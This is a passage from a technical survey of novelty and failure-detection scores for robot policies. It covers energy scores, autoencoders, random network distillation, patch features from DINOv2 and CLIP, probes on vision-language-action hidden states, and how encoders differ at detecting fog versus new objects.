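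A policy that outputs continuous movements has no logits to sum. Deng, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning*, derived a substitute for policies that output a Gaussian distribution over actions, with a standard deviation σ<sub>*i*</sub> for each action dimension. They defined the energy of an action as half its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean. Integrating over all actions, as the original formula sums over all classes, leaves a very simple novelty score, apart from a constant:

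*s*(*x*) = −Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log σ<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*).

Oddly, this score is high when the policy is most certain what to do. Deng and colleagues argue that this happens because these policies learn by practising with their own actions, which tends to widen the spread of actions in states they visit often, especially where several actions work. In a test with a simulated robot arm, states from a task the policy had not learned clustered around a score of 2.8. That is the score when all four standard deviations are at 0.5, the minimum the network allowed.

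Deng and colleagues use the method to decide when an experienced policy should advise one that is still learning, and they did not test it as a failure alarm. They also warn that the link between energy and familiarity may weaken when training data don't come from the policy's own actions. This warning applies to the towel robot, which learns from recorded demonstrations. If the demonstrations are consistent, the policy may be most certain in the most familiar states, and the score would then mark familiar states as unfamiliar.

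Some vision-language-action models (VLAs), which map images and an instruction to actions, do produce logits. OpenVLA divides each of its seven action dimensions into 256 bins and picks a bin much as a classifier picks a class, so an engineer could compute an energy score for each dimension at every step. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) instead uses the entropy of the bin probabilities, which, like softmax confidence, doesn't change when all the logits rise or fall by the same amount. *VLA-Scope* (2026) lists energy among the common OOD scores, but trains classifiers to recognise seven predefined kinds of disturbance in OpenVLA's input.

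"Energy" also has other meanings in robotics papers. The energy score in *ESP* (2026) is a statistical loss for training a policy, computed from distances between generated and demonstrated actions. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calls logpZO an "energy-style residual", although it uses no class logits.

### Autoencoders on pixels

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The first, *g*, compresses the input into a short code, and the second, *h*, called the decoder, expands the code back to the original size. Training on familiar images makes the output as close to the input as possible. At runtime the score is the remaining error, often the mean squared error over the *n* values of the image:

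*s*(*x*) = (1/*n*) ‖*x* − *h*(*g*(*x*))‖².

The code must be short, or the network could learn to copy any image. *Sensing Anomalies as Potential Hazards* (Mantegazza, Redondo and colleagues, 2022) tested several code lengths on mobile-robot images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Longer codes reduced the reconstruction error on both normal and anomalous images, and an intermediate length of 16 numbers best separated the two groups.

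Small objects are hard to detect from pixel errors averaged over a whole frame. Suppose an autoencoder trained on the towel demonstrations reproduces a bare table where the corkscrew lies, so that each of the corkscrew's 10,800 colour values is wrong by 100. This adds only 1.2 to the mean absolute error over the frame's 921,600 values, and a slightly blurred copy of the towel's weave could add as much. One option is to cut the frame into patches and score each separately, so that the corkscrew fills most of a patch.

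### Wild Visual Navigation

When a model reconstructs features from a pretrained encoder, its error doesn't measure how well it reproduces exact colours and textures. *Fast Traversability Estimation for Wild Visual Navigation* (Frey, Mattamala et al., 2023) uses this approach on a four-legged robot that learns within minutes which ground it can walk on. A person drives the robot while it records how closely its actual speed matches the commanded speed, and a close match means the ground is easy to walk on.

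The system divides each camera image into 100 segments of similar-looking pixels. For each segment, it averages features from a vision transformer, trained without labels by a method called DINO, into 90 numbers. A small network compresses these to 32 numbers and then reconstructs the 90. The network trains only on segments that the robot has walked over, so it should soon reconstruct grass underfoot well, but not trees or sky.

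To turn the error *L* into a confidence, the system computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the errors on walked-over segments in the current training batch. Confidence is 1 for any segment with an error below μ. Above μ it falls along a Gaussian curve:

*c* = exp(−(*L* − μ)² / (2(*k*σ)²)),

with *k* = 2 in most of the experiments. If μ were 0.5 and σ were 0.1, an error of 0.7 would give a confidence of 0.61, and an error of 1.1 would give 0.01. The scale has to be recomputed continually because the network keeps learning as the robot walks.

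This confidence controls how a second part of the network learns to predict whether ground is walkable, rather than triggering an alarm. For segments the robot has never touched, the training target is zero, meaning "not walkable", and the weight of each example is 1 − *c*. An untouched tree has low confidence, so it counts almost fully as an obstacle. Untouched grass beside the robot's path has high confidence, so training nearly ignores it. This keeps the system from learning that grass is an obstacle just because the robot hasn't stepped on that patch.

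After two minutes of driving in a woodland, the robot reached all eight goals an operator had placed behind trees. It also followed a park footpath for up to 1.4 km, with some human corrections. In one of the three footpath runs, Frey and colleagues raised *k* to 3 and loosened the threshold for walkable ground. The robot then strayed onto muddy grass that looked like the path, and a person had to intervene. These trials test the whole navigation system, so they don't show how well the reconstruction error alone detects unfamiliar ground.

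A follow-up, *Wild Visual Navigation* (2024), extended the closed-loop tests to indoor scenes and released the code with pretrained models. Its main open problems are in other parts of the system, namely using traction to measure how walkable ground is and projecting image predictions onto the terrain map.

### Imitating a random network

Random network distillation (RND) replaces the input with an arbitrary target. It began as a way to encourage exploration in reinforcement learning. An engineer creates a network *g* with random weights and freezes it, then trains a second network *f* to give the same outputs on familiar data. The score is their disagreement:

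*s*(*z*) = ‖*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)‖.

*f* has learned to match *g*'s outputs on familiar inputs. It has had no examples of unfamiliar inputs, so the two should differ there. An autoencoder can come close to learning a general rule for copying, which would work on unfamiliar inputs too. RND has no such rule to learn, because *g* computes an arbitrary function. But RND would also fail if *f* learned to match *g* on unfamiliar inputs. If *g* were linear, a linear *f* trained on enough varied examples would match it everywhere, so the score would always be zero.

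*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) applies RND to the embeddings of the robot's policy. Both networks share the policy's frozen encoder, so *f* can train on a small set of successful rollouts. The network *f* is slightly larger than *g* so that it can imitate *g* well. The system, FIPER, adds up the scores over a short time window and raises an alarm only if the total is high and the policy's actions are unusually uncertain.

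*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) computes RND on embeddings of a VLA's predicted actions as a baseline. *SAFE* (2025) and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* train one detector on successful rollouts and another on failed ones, then subtract the second score from the first. The difference is high when an embedding resembles failures more than successes. This method is closer to a failure classifier than to a novelty score, and it requires recorded failures.

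### Reconstruction by diffusion

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from familiar data. To use one for reconstruction, an engineer adds noise to a new image, runs the model to remove it, and measures how far the result is from the original. The amount of noise plays the same role as the code length in an autoencoder. If there is too little, the corkscrew remains visible and the model restores it. Too much noise also hides the position of the towel, so the model puts it in a different place and even familiar frames have large errors.

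Many robot policies are diffusion models that turn noise into actions. Römer and colleagues mention an earlier method that predicts when such a policy will fail from its training loss, which measures how well the policy removes noise. They note that the method doesn't directly apply to policies based on flow matching, a related technique in which the network learns a velocity from noise towards data.

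*Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates* (2026) offers a score for that case. It takes an action sequence *a* proposed for an image *I*, runs a flow model trained on expert actions backwards for one step, and squares the length of the result:

*s*(*a*; *I*) = ‖*a* − *v*(*a*, 1 | *I*)‖²,

where *v* is the learned velocity at the data end of the flow. This has the same form as logpZO, so it too is closer to a reconstruction error than to a density. It measures how unusual the action is for the image, and may stay low in a strange scene if the action still fits. When the score alone guided a search for better actions, task success improved on all three simulated tasks.

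### When the copy is too good

All these reconstruction scores work only if a network trained on familiar inputs reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly. An autoencoder's loss doesn't enforce this, because it is computed only on familiar inputs.

A linear autoencoder with a one-number code, trained on the two-number feature from the Mahalanobis example (standard deviations 2 and 0.2), keeps only the direction of largest variance, just as PCA does. It reconstructs the point (0, 1) as (0, 0), so it correctly gives an error for a point that PCA-kmeans missed. But it reconstructs (20, 0) perfectly, so it misses a point ten standard deviations from the mean. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that for PCA and linear autoencoders, perfectly reconstructed points exist at any distance from the data. Networks with the common ReLU activation can become linear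 beyond the edge of their training data, and they showed the same fault in small experiments. Switching from pixels to features doesn't remove the fault, because the proof applies to any list of numbers.

Bouman and Heskes also trained an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s. By searching the space of two-number codes, they found an image that resembled none of these digits but had an error of 0.014, far below the lowest error on any training image, 8.47. Whether this failure occurred depended on the random starting weights and the choice of digits, and it sometimes disappeared and returned during training. A detector that passes one round of tests may therefore still have it.

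Simple images can have low reconstruction error even when they are unfamiliar. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, trained an autoencoder on CIFAR-10 and measured an AUROC of 0.175 for images of house numbers and 0.006 for plain grey images. Almost every grey image had a lower error than almost any familiar photograph, because a uniform colour is easier to copy than a detailed photograph. Reversing the sign of the score wouldn't help, since random noise had an AUROC of 1.0 and would then score as more familiar than the photographs.

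A robot's detector could score a frame from a covered lens as the most normal of the day, yet flag a crumpled towel on a cluttered but familiar table. Mantegazza and colleagues saw a similar effect when a drone flew through artificial mist. AUROC was 0.10 on full-resolution patches, because each patch of mist has little contrast and is easy to reconstruct. It rose to 0.95 when they shrank the whole frame to 64 by 64 pixels. But at that size, the autoencoder's AUROC was only 0.48, no better than chance, for a strip of tape stretched across the drone's path.

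### Proposed remedies

The normalized autoencoder by Yoon and colleagues is the most direct attempt to stop an autoencoder from copying unfamiliar inputs. It turns the reconstruction error *l*(*x*) into a probability density, *p*(*x*) = exp(−*l*(*x*)/*T*)/Ω, where Ω makes the total probability equal one. Raising the density of familiar images then requires lowering it elsewhere. Training repeatedly searches for images that the network copies well and raises their error, while lowering the error on familiar images.

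With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, AUROC rose to 0.963 for grey images and 0.920 for house numbers. Yoon and colleagues also left out one handwritten digit at a time and treated it as unfamiliar. The ordinary autoencoder averaged 0.677, partly because it could assemble the missing digit from pieces of the others, and the normalized one averaged 0.955. This result depends heavily on how the search starts, and two standard starting methods gave about 0.68, no better than the ordinary autoencoder. The search also slows training, and these tests used images of at most 32 by 32 pixels, far smaller than a robot's camera frames.

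Other remedies address only part of the problem. An autoencoder with a memory of familiar patterns copies fewer unfamiliar images, but Yoon and colleagues point out that it can also copy familiar ones worse, which would add false alarms. Another remedy is to add a distance or density score on the code. In the two-number example, a Mahalanobis distance on the code would catch the point (20, 0). Bouman and Heskes caution that this doesn't always work, because an unfamiliar image can have a code close to those of normal data. They recommend that, before relying on any trained autoencoder, users search it for strange inputs that it copies well, using an optimisation method when the code is too long to search by eye.

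## Should the score use the robot policy's own features or a general encoder?

Since no score can detect what the encoder leaves out, the choice of encoder matters at least as much as the choice of score. The towel robot's features can come from three sources. An engineer can run a general encoder with frozen weights, such as CLIP or DINOv2, alongside the policy. The policy usually also has its own image encoder, which was trained with the rest of the network to fold towels. If the policy is a VLA, the engineer can also use its hidden states, the vectors that one layer of the network passes to the next on the way to an action.

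### What each source keeps and loses

An encoder trained with the policy learns only from how closely the robot's movements match the demonstrated ones. Training therefore strongly favors representing the edges of the towel and the position of the gripper, but not a corkscrew, because every demonstration took place on a bare table. The corkscrew may still change the feature, but the training doesn't guarantee it. If the feature stays the same, the policy moves as if the table were bare, and the monitor, which uses the same feature, accepts the frame as familiar. The loss of detail can also prevent needless alarms, since a new poster on the wall may leave the feature unchanged.

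A general encoder has learned from a far wider range of images than the policy has. CLIP learned from captions, while DINOv2 learned to give consistent outputs for different crops of the same picture and to fill in hidden patches. Both should be able to distinguish a corkscrew from a bare table, but they also respond to posters, visitors and the weather outside the window. The better choice between CLIP and DINOv2 may depend on whether the light or the objects are likely to change.

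A general encoder also stays the same when the policy changes. With the policy's own encoder, each retraining makes the stored features obsolete, so an engineer has to encode the reference set again and choose a new threshold. Scores from before and after retraining also can't be compared directly, as with the rice-scooping policies.

VLA hidden states fall between the two. As *SAFE* notes, a VLA starts from a vision-language model trained on large collections of images and text, then learns from robot demonstrations. Its hidden states may therefore retain some knowledge of corkscrews. They also depend on the instruction. A picture of a towel gives the same CLIP feature whether the instruction is to fold the towel or to throw it in a basket, but the hidden states differ. The policy computes these vectors anyway, so reading them takes almost no extra computation. But a high score doesn't show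 whether the image or the instruction was unfamiliar.

Direct comparisons on robots are scarce. Agia and colleagues tested CLIP, ResNet (a standard image network) and the policy's own encoder, but as predictors of failure rather than of out-of-distribution inputs. Most other evidence for general encoders comes from collections of photographs, and most evidence for hidden states comes from failure detection, so the results are hard to compare.

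### One feature per image or one per patch

A general encoder of this kind cuts the image into small squares called patches and produces a feature for each patch, and usually one for the whole image too. DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, produces both, according to *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge*, a 2026 benchmark of detectors for small computers.

A whole-image feature can hide a small object, just as an average pixel error can. *ProCon* (2026), a method for finding defects, shrinks each image to 392 by 392 pixels, which gives DINOv2 a grid of 28 by 28, or 784 patches. The corkscrew covers about 1.2% of the towel robot's frame, or roughly nine patches. If it moves the feature of each of those patches by one unit in the same direction, the average over all patches moves by only 9/784, or 0.011 units. A slight change in the light could easily move the average more. The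 encoder's own whole-image feature is a learned summary, so it may give the corkscrew more or less weight than a plain average would.

Damm, Laszkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *AnomalyDINO*, score the patches separately. They store the DINOv2 features of all patches from one or a few normal images in a memory bank *M*. For each patch feature *p* of a new image, they find the cosine distance to the nearest stored patch:

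*d*(*p*; *M*) = min<sub>*m* ∈ *M*</sub> (1 − cos(*p*, *m*)).

The image's score is the average of the highest 1% of these distances, or about eight of the 784 patches, so the corkscrew could determine the score by itself. Damm and colleagues chose the top 1% because an average over the whole image would dilute a small defect, while the single highest distance would depend on one odd patch. A map of the distances also shows the operator where the strange object is.

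All the evidence for this method comes from industrial inspection. With a single normal image per product, it raised the best AUROC on MVTec-AD, a standard set of photographs of manufactured goods, from 93.1% to 96.6%. The defects are mostly scratches, dents and missing parts. Damm and colleagues state that they don't target semantic anomalies, which would include a corkscrew on a towel table. Patch features are therefore promising for a robot, but a moving arm and a changing scene make the setting much harder.

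Two of the method's refinements could make it work worse on a robot. To avoid false alarms from the background, Damm and colleagues use the DINOv2 features to separate the main object from its surroundings, and score only the object. On the folding table, that mask might keep the towel and discard the corkscrew. They also add rotated copies of the normal images to the bank, which helps with screws that lie at any angle. They warn that this hurts detection when the rotation is itself the fault, so the score could miss a mug lying on its side.

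The bank also needs a lot of memory. The 60 towel demonstrations contain 9,000 frames. Storing one DINOv2 feature of 768 numbers per frame takes 28 MB at four bytes per number, but storing 784 patch features per frame takes 21.7 GB. Keeping only one frame per second cuts this to 2.2 GB. Finer patches make the bank grow faster. In *When More References Hurt* (2026), a paper on detecting defects in steel, ten images give 64,000 patch features.

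That study is mainly about a different problem, defects in the reference images. Only two of its ten images are known to be free of them. Once a defect is in the bank, similar defects have a close neighbour there and score as normal. The equivalent for a robot would be a successful demonstration in which someone's hand crossed the camera's view. A few such frames would hardly change an average, but with a nearest-neighbour score, one matching patch is enough for a hand to count as normal.

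More patches also mean more chances of a false alarm. Suppose one familiar patch in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, and any such patch triggers the alarm. If the 784 patches were independent, 7.5% of familiar frames would trigger it. The real rate would be lower because neighbouring patches resemble each other. An engineer can avoid this problem by setting the threshold on the whole frame's score, but the threshold then has to be higher, and faint anomalies may score below it.

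### Distance scores inside a VLA

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, tested distance scores on the hidden states of two recent VLAs, π<sub>0.5</sub> and GR00T-N1.7. They collected 3,180 simulated episodes, about half of them failures, and 399 rollouts of GR00T on a real Kinova arm, of which 254 failed. The arm's eight tasks included closing a drawer, stacking a block and putting a mushroom on a plate.

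At each step they averaged the hidden vectors separately for the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction, then joined the three averages into one feature of 6,144 numbers. Each camera gets a single whole-image feature, so averaging could remove the signal from a small object here too.

The experiment used the distances to detect failure. It scored each step by its distance to the successful training steps minus its distance to the failed ones, the same subtraction that *SAFE* applies to RND. Such a score can miss a very strange frame. Suppose the successes lie around (0, 0) and the failures around (4, 0). A new feature at (4, 0) scores 4 − 0 = 4, which correctly suggests failure. A feature at (2, 30) is far from all the training data, but it scores 0 because it is about 30 units from both groups. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a plain novelty score would detect unfamiliar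 images.

A language model used the video to determine when each failure happened, and an alarm counted only if it came no later than that. Podolinsky and colleagues plotted the share of failures caught in time against the share of successful rollouts flagged (the false-alarm rate), and averaged the curve between false-alarm rates of 0% and 40%. A perfect detector scores 100. A random ranking flags equal shares of failures and successes, so it would score 20 if timing didn't matter. Because late alarms count as misses, a poor detector can score below 20.

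The table gives the results on tasks in the training data and, after the arrow, on tasks outside it. VLA-TuG is their own detector, a small recurrent network that they trained on the same features to predict failure. Such a network is called a probe.

| Test | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | PCA-kmeans | VLA-TuG |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LIBERO, π<sub>0.5</sub> | 85.7 → 40.2 | 73.1 → 24.2 | 35.7 → 12.9 | 75.1 → 47.9 |
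| LIBERO, GR00T | 70.7 → 29.2 | 56.0 → 23.1 | 44.5 → 20.0 | 70.5 → 47.4 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 69.6 → 30.6 | 70.5 → 28.5 | 31.7 → 25.0 | 67.9 → 40.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations | 64.4 → 22.3 | 65.4 → 19.7 | 35.3 → 32.5 | 67.0 → 47.0 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 71.2 → 15.9 | 68.5 → 19.0 | 37.8 → 20.7 | 67.8 → 39.0 |
| Real robot, GR00T | 43.0 → 19.6 | 45.1 → 8.3 | 24.0 → 19.4 | 47.6 → 25.8 |

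On familiar tasks, a simple distance score, either Mahalanobis or nearest neighbours, had the best result of all nine detectors in three of the six tests. On unfamiliar tasks, the distance scores' results fell by more than half every time, and several were no better than chance. The probe's results also fell, but they remained better than those of every distance score.

The likely reason is that a new task puts even successful steps far from all the training data. The difference between two large distances then depends more on incidental geometry than on how the task is going. A simpler summary of the data doesn't solve this, since PCA-kmeans was weak even on familiar tasks.

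The policies rarely failed on the original LIBERO tasks, so half of the LIBERO episodes have an obstructed camera view. A score that only detected the obstruction could have separated some failures from successes. The real-robot figures are noisy because each run had only 12 to 14 successful rollouts for calibration. The standard deviation of the nearest-neighbour result on new tasks, 12.8, is larger than the result itself. VLA-TuG led on the real robot, but an earlier probe from *SAFE* scored 25.1 on the new tasks and moved ahead when the failure times were set one second later.

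Podolinsky and colleagues also tested on LIBERO-X whether calibrated false-alarm rates carry over to new tasks, using their probe's scores rather than the distances. Conformal prediction, a standard method, sets the threshold from the scores of successful calibration rollouts. With a constant threshold and a target of flagging at most 20% of successful rollouts, it flagged 37.2% of them on new tasks. For targets between 15% and 50%, it met the target on new tasks in at most 21% of the 14 runs.

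A stricter method, Learn-then-Test, also requires the detector to catch a minimum share of failures in time, and returns no threshold if the calibration data can't support both requirements. For the same targets, it returned a threshold in 7 to 10 of the 14 runs, and the false-alarm rate on new tasks stayed within the target in 40% to 86% of those runs. It never returned a threshold for a target of 10%. So even a good probe doesn't give a dependable false-alarm rate on tasks missing from the calibration set, and there is little reason to expect the distance scores, which degraded more, to do better.

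### Memory and time

Podolinsky and colleagues measured what each detector has to store and how long it takes to score one new step on LIBERO-X, using an RTX 4090 graphics card or four processor threads:

| Score | Memory | Graphics card | Processor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nearest neighbours | 3,056 MB | 13.2 ms | 369 ms |
| Mahalanobis | 302 MB | 0.41 ms | 5.4 ms |
| PCA-kmeans | 1.6 MB | 0.12 ms | 0.06 ms |
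| VLA-TuG | 26.5 MB | 0.12 ms | 0.94 ms |

The memory figures follow from the formulas. At four bytes per number, a feature of 6,144 numbers takes 24,576 bytes, so 3,056 MB holds the features from about 124,000 training steps. The Mahalanobis score needs two matrices of 6,144 by 6,144 numbers, one for successes and one for failures. Together they take 302 MB, regardless of the number of training steps.

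In these simulations the policy chose new actions every 400 ms, so all the scores were fast enough, though nearest-neighbour search on the CPU used almost the whole interval. The real robot had only 120 ms per step, so searching a bank of the same size would have been too slow without a graphics card. Storing fewer steps would speed up the search.

A separate general encoder adds running time and memory use. *LUMIN* (2026) compares several detectors for industrial inspection. Two that use DINOv3 take 75 and 77 ms per image, and one that uses CLIP with its text encoder takes 927 ms. The DINOv3 model occupies 1.14 GB of memory and the CLIP model 1.60 GB. At 75 ms, a monitor could check about 13 images a second from one camera, which is enough for many manipulation tasks. This still takes far more computation than reading a vector the policy has already computed. The benchmark for small computers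 uses a smaller encoder, the smallest DINOv3, which has 21 million parameters.

### Do trained probes always win?

*SAFE* and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* ran similar comparisons, again with distances that use failed rollouts. The gap between distances and probes was sometimes much smaller than in the VLA-TuG study. Averaged over four simulated tests of OpenVLA and versions of π<sub>0</sub>, *SAFE* reports these AUROCs for telling failed rollouts from successful ones:

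- Mahalanobis: 80.3% on familiar tasks and 67.5% on new ones
- Nearest neighbours by cosine distance: 81.3% and 73.9%
- The better of its two probes on new tasks: 81.4% and 78.0%

On familiar tasks, the Mahalanobis distance and the two probes perform about equally. On new tasks, the Mahalanobis distance beat both probes in one of the four tests, π<sub>0</sub> on LIBERO.

One explanation is that some policies fail in similar ways across tasks. When *SAFE* plotted the hidden states of π<sub>0</sub>-FAST on LIBERO in two dimensions, failed rollouts from different tasks gathered in one region. This policy mostly failed by making unstable movements that carried the arm into odd positions. If a rollout from a new task failed in this way, it would land near the stored failures, and a distance score could catch it. The failures did not gather in one region in the plot for a real Franka arm, where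 the 13 tasks were more varied.

The real-robot results from both papers are below. *SAFE* tested π<sub>0</sub>-FAST on the Franka arm and measured AUROC. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* tested π<sub>0.5</sub> on an xArm 6 and measured balanced accuracy at thresholds set for false-alarm rates of 15% to 25%. Random guessing would score 50% on both metrics.

| Test | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | Paper's own probe |
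|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Franka, 13 tasks | 75.5% → 53.9% | 80.4% → 60.3% | 86.8% → 64.2% |
| xArm, cubes | 68.3% → 68.1% | 67.4% → 65.8% | 96.6% → 91.4% |
| xArm, kitchen | 77.9% → 63.0% | 69.3% → 64.4% | 96.8% → 97.2% |

The probes outperform the distances in each comparison, but the distances don't always do much worse on new tasks, and their performance hardly changed on the cube tasks. How far a score drops presumably depends on how different the new tasks are, and moving another cube may differ little from moving the first. The Franka result is discouraging for both approaches, because even a probe trained on labelled failures reached only 64.2% on new tasks.

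*SAFE* also argues against using novelty as a failure alarm for general-purpose robots. A VLA is meant to take on tasks outside its training data, and it often succeeds, so a monitor that treats every unfamiliar task as a failure would flag the successes that make the model useful. The argument is much weaker for a towel robot that does one job all day, because unfamiliar frames are rare and worth checking. The choice also depends on whether there are recorded failures to train a probe on.

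*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* compared a probe on OpenVLA's hidden states with Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model prompted to judge from the camera images whether OpenVLA was failing. The vision-language model reached a balanced accuracy of 71.2% and took 2.3 seconds per step, while the probe reached 84.3% in about a millisecond. But the probe was trained on labelled rollouts and the vision-language model was only prompted, so it's unclear how much of the gap came from the features.

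### Which layer to read

A VLA has dozens of layers, and the three studies use features from different ones. *SAFE* uses the last layer before the action. Podolinsky and colleagues use layer 18 of π<sub>0.5</sub> and layer 16 of GR00T, but they didn't study the choice systematically.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* trained a separate probe on each of OpenVLA's 32 layers. Layers from about the 20th on generally did better than early ones, but the good layers differed by only about three percentage points. The average over all layers matched or beat the best single layer, with a balanced accuracy of 85.2% on familiar tasks and 83.4% on new ones.

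The choice of layer may matter more for a distance score than for a probe, because a probe can learn to ignore the parts of a feature unrelated to failure, while a nearest-neighbour distance counts them all. An engineer who wants a distance score should therefore repeat the test with that score and keep some whole tasks out of the reference set. In the VLA-TuG study, results on familiar tasks would have favoured the Mahalanobis distance for π<sub>0.5</sub>, and only the new tasks showed how much its score would drop.

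## Do the scores notice changed appearance and new content equally well?

The scores don't detect changed appearance and new content equally well, and which one a monitor misses depends on its encoder and score. The best evidence comes from street scenes rather than robot workspaces. Keser and colleagues used the training images of Cityscapes, photographs taken from a car in German cities, as their reference set. They used the Cityscapes validation images as familiar test images and took images with new objects or changed weather from other collections. The percentages below are FPR95 values, here the share of unfamiliar images that the monitor misses. Random guessing would give 95%.

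### Four encoders on a German street

The benchmark covers four families of encoder: CLIP, DINOv2, its predecessor DINO, and Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects described in text. Keser and colleagues used only the image encoders and modelled the features from each in five ways. A Gaussian mixture and a normalizing flow estimate density. A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around the reference features. The other two methods use cosine similarity, either averaged over all reference features or measured against their mean. These two hardly differ, because the average similarity is the dot product of the new feature's direction with the average reference direction. Both compare an image with a single average, so they work poorly when the reference features form separate clusters.

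Lost and Found, the first object test, contains real photographs of hazards such as lost cargo on German roads. The second object test uses Cityscapes images into which a generative model painted new objects. The fog and lens flare are synthetic. The second part of each encoder's name is the network's version.

| Encoder and score | Real objects | Painted-in objects | Light fog | Dense fog | Lens flare |
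|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP RN50x64, mixture | 23% | 53% | 76% | 26% | 62% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, mixture | 33% | 48% | 57% | 18% | 43% |
| DINO ViT-B/8, mixture | 45% | 59% | 72% | 35% | 51% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L, mixture | 52% | 74% | 92% | 84% | 88% |
| DINOv2 ViT-G, mixture | 39% | 71% | 89% | 73% | 88% |
| Grounding DINO SwinB, mixture | 32% | 58% | 79% | 17% | 26% |
| Grounding DINO SwinB, flow | 16% | 2% | 36% | 0% | 5% |

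The columns cannot be compared directly, because whether fog is harder to notice than a lost box depends on how thick the fog is, as the two fog columns show. Comparing encoders on the same images is more informative. With the mixture, switching from CLIP RN50x64 to DINOv2 ViT-G raises the share of missed images from 23% to 39% for real objects, but from 26% to 73% for dense fog. The contrast is sharper with average cosine similarity, where the share rises from 24% to 30% for objects and from 30% to 76% for fog, according to the full tables in the preprint by Keser and colleagues.

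DINOv2 can therefore come close to CLIP on real objects while missing most of the fog. Every version of DINOv2 missed at least 66% of the dense fog images with the mixture. DINOv2 also did worse than CLIP on the painted-in objects, so its weakness isn't limited to changes in appearance.

Grounding DINO with a flow has the best result in every column, but the encoder is not the only reason. With the same encoder, average cosine similarity missed 83% of the painted-in objects, the mixture missed 58% and the flow missed 2%. The features also combine the outputs of the network's last three layers, which may also help. The 2% is suspiciously low compared with the 16% missed on real objects. A generative model may leave traces in the pixels it paints, so the flow could be detecting the editing as well as the object.

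The results are similar for real bad weather. The ACDC collection pairs photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness with clear-weather ones of the same places. With the mixture, CLIP ViT-B/16 missed 7% of the fog images and 5% of the snow images, while DINOv2 ViT-G missed 63% and 49%. At night their miss rates were about equal, at 34% and 31%.

The published paper implies that the reference set for these tests was Cityscapes, but the preprint describes clear-weather ACDC images and reports identical results. The preprint's version is more plausible because it gives the setup in detail. A clear-weather ACDC reference set would also make the test fairer, since a score that compared ACDC with Cityscapes could succeed by detecting a different camera.

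Rain can put drops on the lens or change the scene itself. Grounding DINO with a flow flagged every synthetic image with water drops on the lens but missed 35% of the ACDC rain images, which mostly show wet roads after the rain has stopped. Keser and colleagues suggest that the encoders respond more to disturbances at the camera than to changes in the scene. CLIP's results don't fit this explanation well, because its RN50x64 version with a flow missed 47% of the images with lens flare but only 3% of those with real snow.

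### Did the encoder or the score make the difference?

Keser and colleagues conclude that general encoders with density scores outperform existing methods. But they computed the baseline scores on DeepLabV3+, a network trained on Cityscapes to label every pixel, so their comparison changed both the encoder and the score. With this network, nearest neighbours missed 78% of the real objects and 88% of the dense fog. Energy missed 97% and 99%, slightly worse than guessing. The benchmark doesn't include nearest neighbours on CLIP or Grounding DINO features, so these figures provide little evidence about the score itself.

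Fog did affect the segmentation network. GradNorm, a baseline that uses the network's gradients instead of its outputs alone, missed only 6% of the dense fog images but 94% of the painted-in objects. Changing the score on a single network can therefore raise fog detection from almost none of the images to almost all of them, without a similar gain for new objects.

A cleaner comparison keeps the mixture fixed and uses a ResNet-50 in both cases. One version learned from ImageNet labels and the other from CLIP's captions:

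| ResNet-50 trained on | Real objects | Painted-in objects | Dense fog | Drops on lens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNet labels | 62% | 75% | 28% | 23% |
| CLIP captions | 36% | 66% | 47% | 43% |

Here CLIP's training improved detection of new objects but worsened detection of changed appearance. The first effect also appears with a flow, but the second is doubtful because two tables disagree. The comparison table lists CLIP with a flow as missing 53% in dense fog, while the preprint's full table lists 23% and gives 53% for the support vector machine. The comparison table probably took its figure from the wrong column. If 23% is correct, CLIP and ImageNet training are about equal on fog with a flow, since the ImageNet version missed 25%.

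### Why might an encoder miss fog?

DINOv2's training may have taught it to ignore changes like fog. Self-supervised encoders of this kind learn to give similar features to copies of the same picture with different crops, colours and sharpness. Fog washes out colour and contrast much as some of these alterations do, so it may change a street's feature only slightly. The benchmark doesn't test this interpretation.

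In the nearest test, *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to predict from an image's feature how software had processed the image. With encoders trained on images and captions, such as CLIP, the classifiers could exceed 80% accuracy at recognising the level of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing. They generally did worst with self-supervised encoders, including DINOv2.

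Ramos and colleagues also looked at each photograph's ten nearest neighbours in feature space. With one version of CLIP, 70% of the neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not), compared with 54% for DINOv2. They then trained a CLIP-type model with and without strong alterations to the training images, and the alterations reduced how much its features revealed about image processing. This supports the proposed mechanism, though they caution that they can't be certain of the cause. The camera and processing differences they studied are also often invisible to people, and they did not test fog.

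DINO doesn't fit this explanation well. It also learned from altered copies, yet its ViT-B/8 version missed only 35% of the dense fog with the mixture, about half as much as DINOv2 ViT-G. Keser and colleagues note in their preprint that DINOv2's training set contains Cityscapes and ACDC, while DINO learned only from ImageNet. They argue that this overlap can't explain their best results, which came from other encoders, but it could still have affected DINOv2's poor results.

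Because CLIP is sensitive to the camera, replacing a robot's camera or changing its image compression could raise the novelty score of every frame, even if the kitchen looks the same to a person. The reference and calibration frames should therefore come from the camera and software settings that the robot will use.

### Perfect scores on Indian roads

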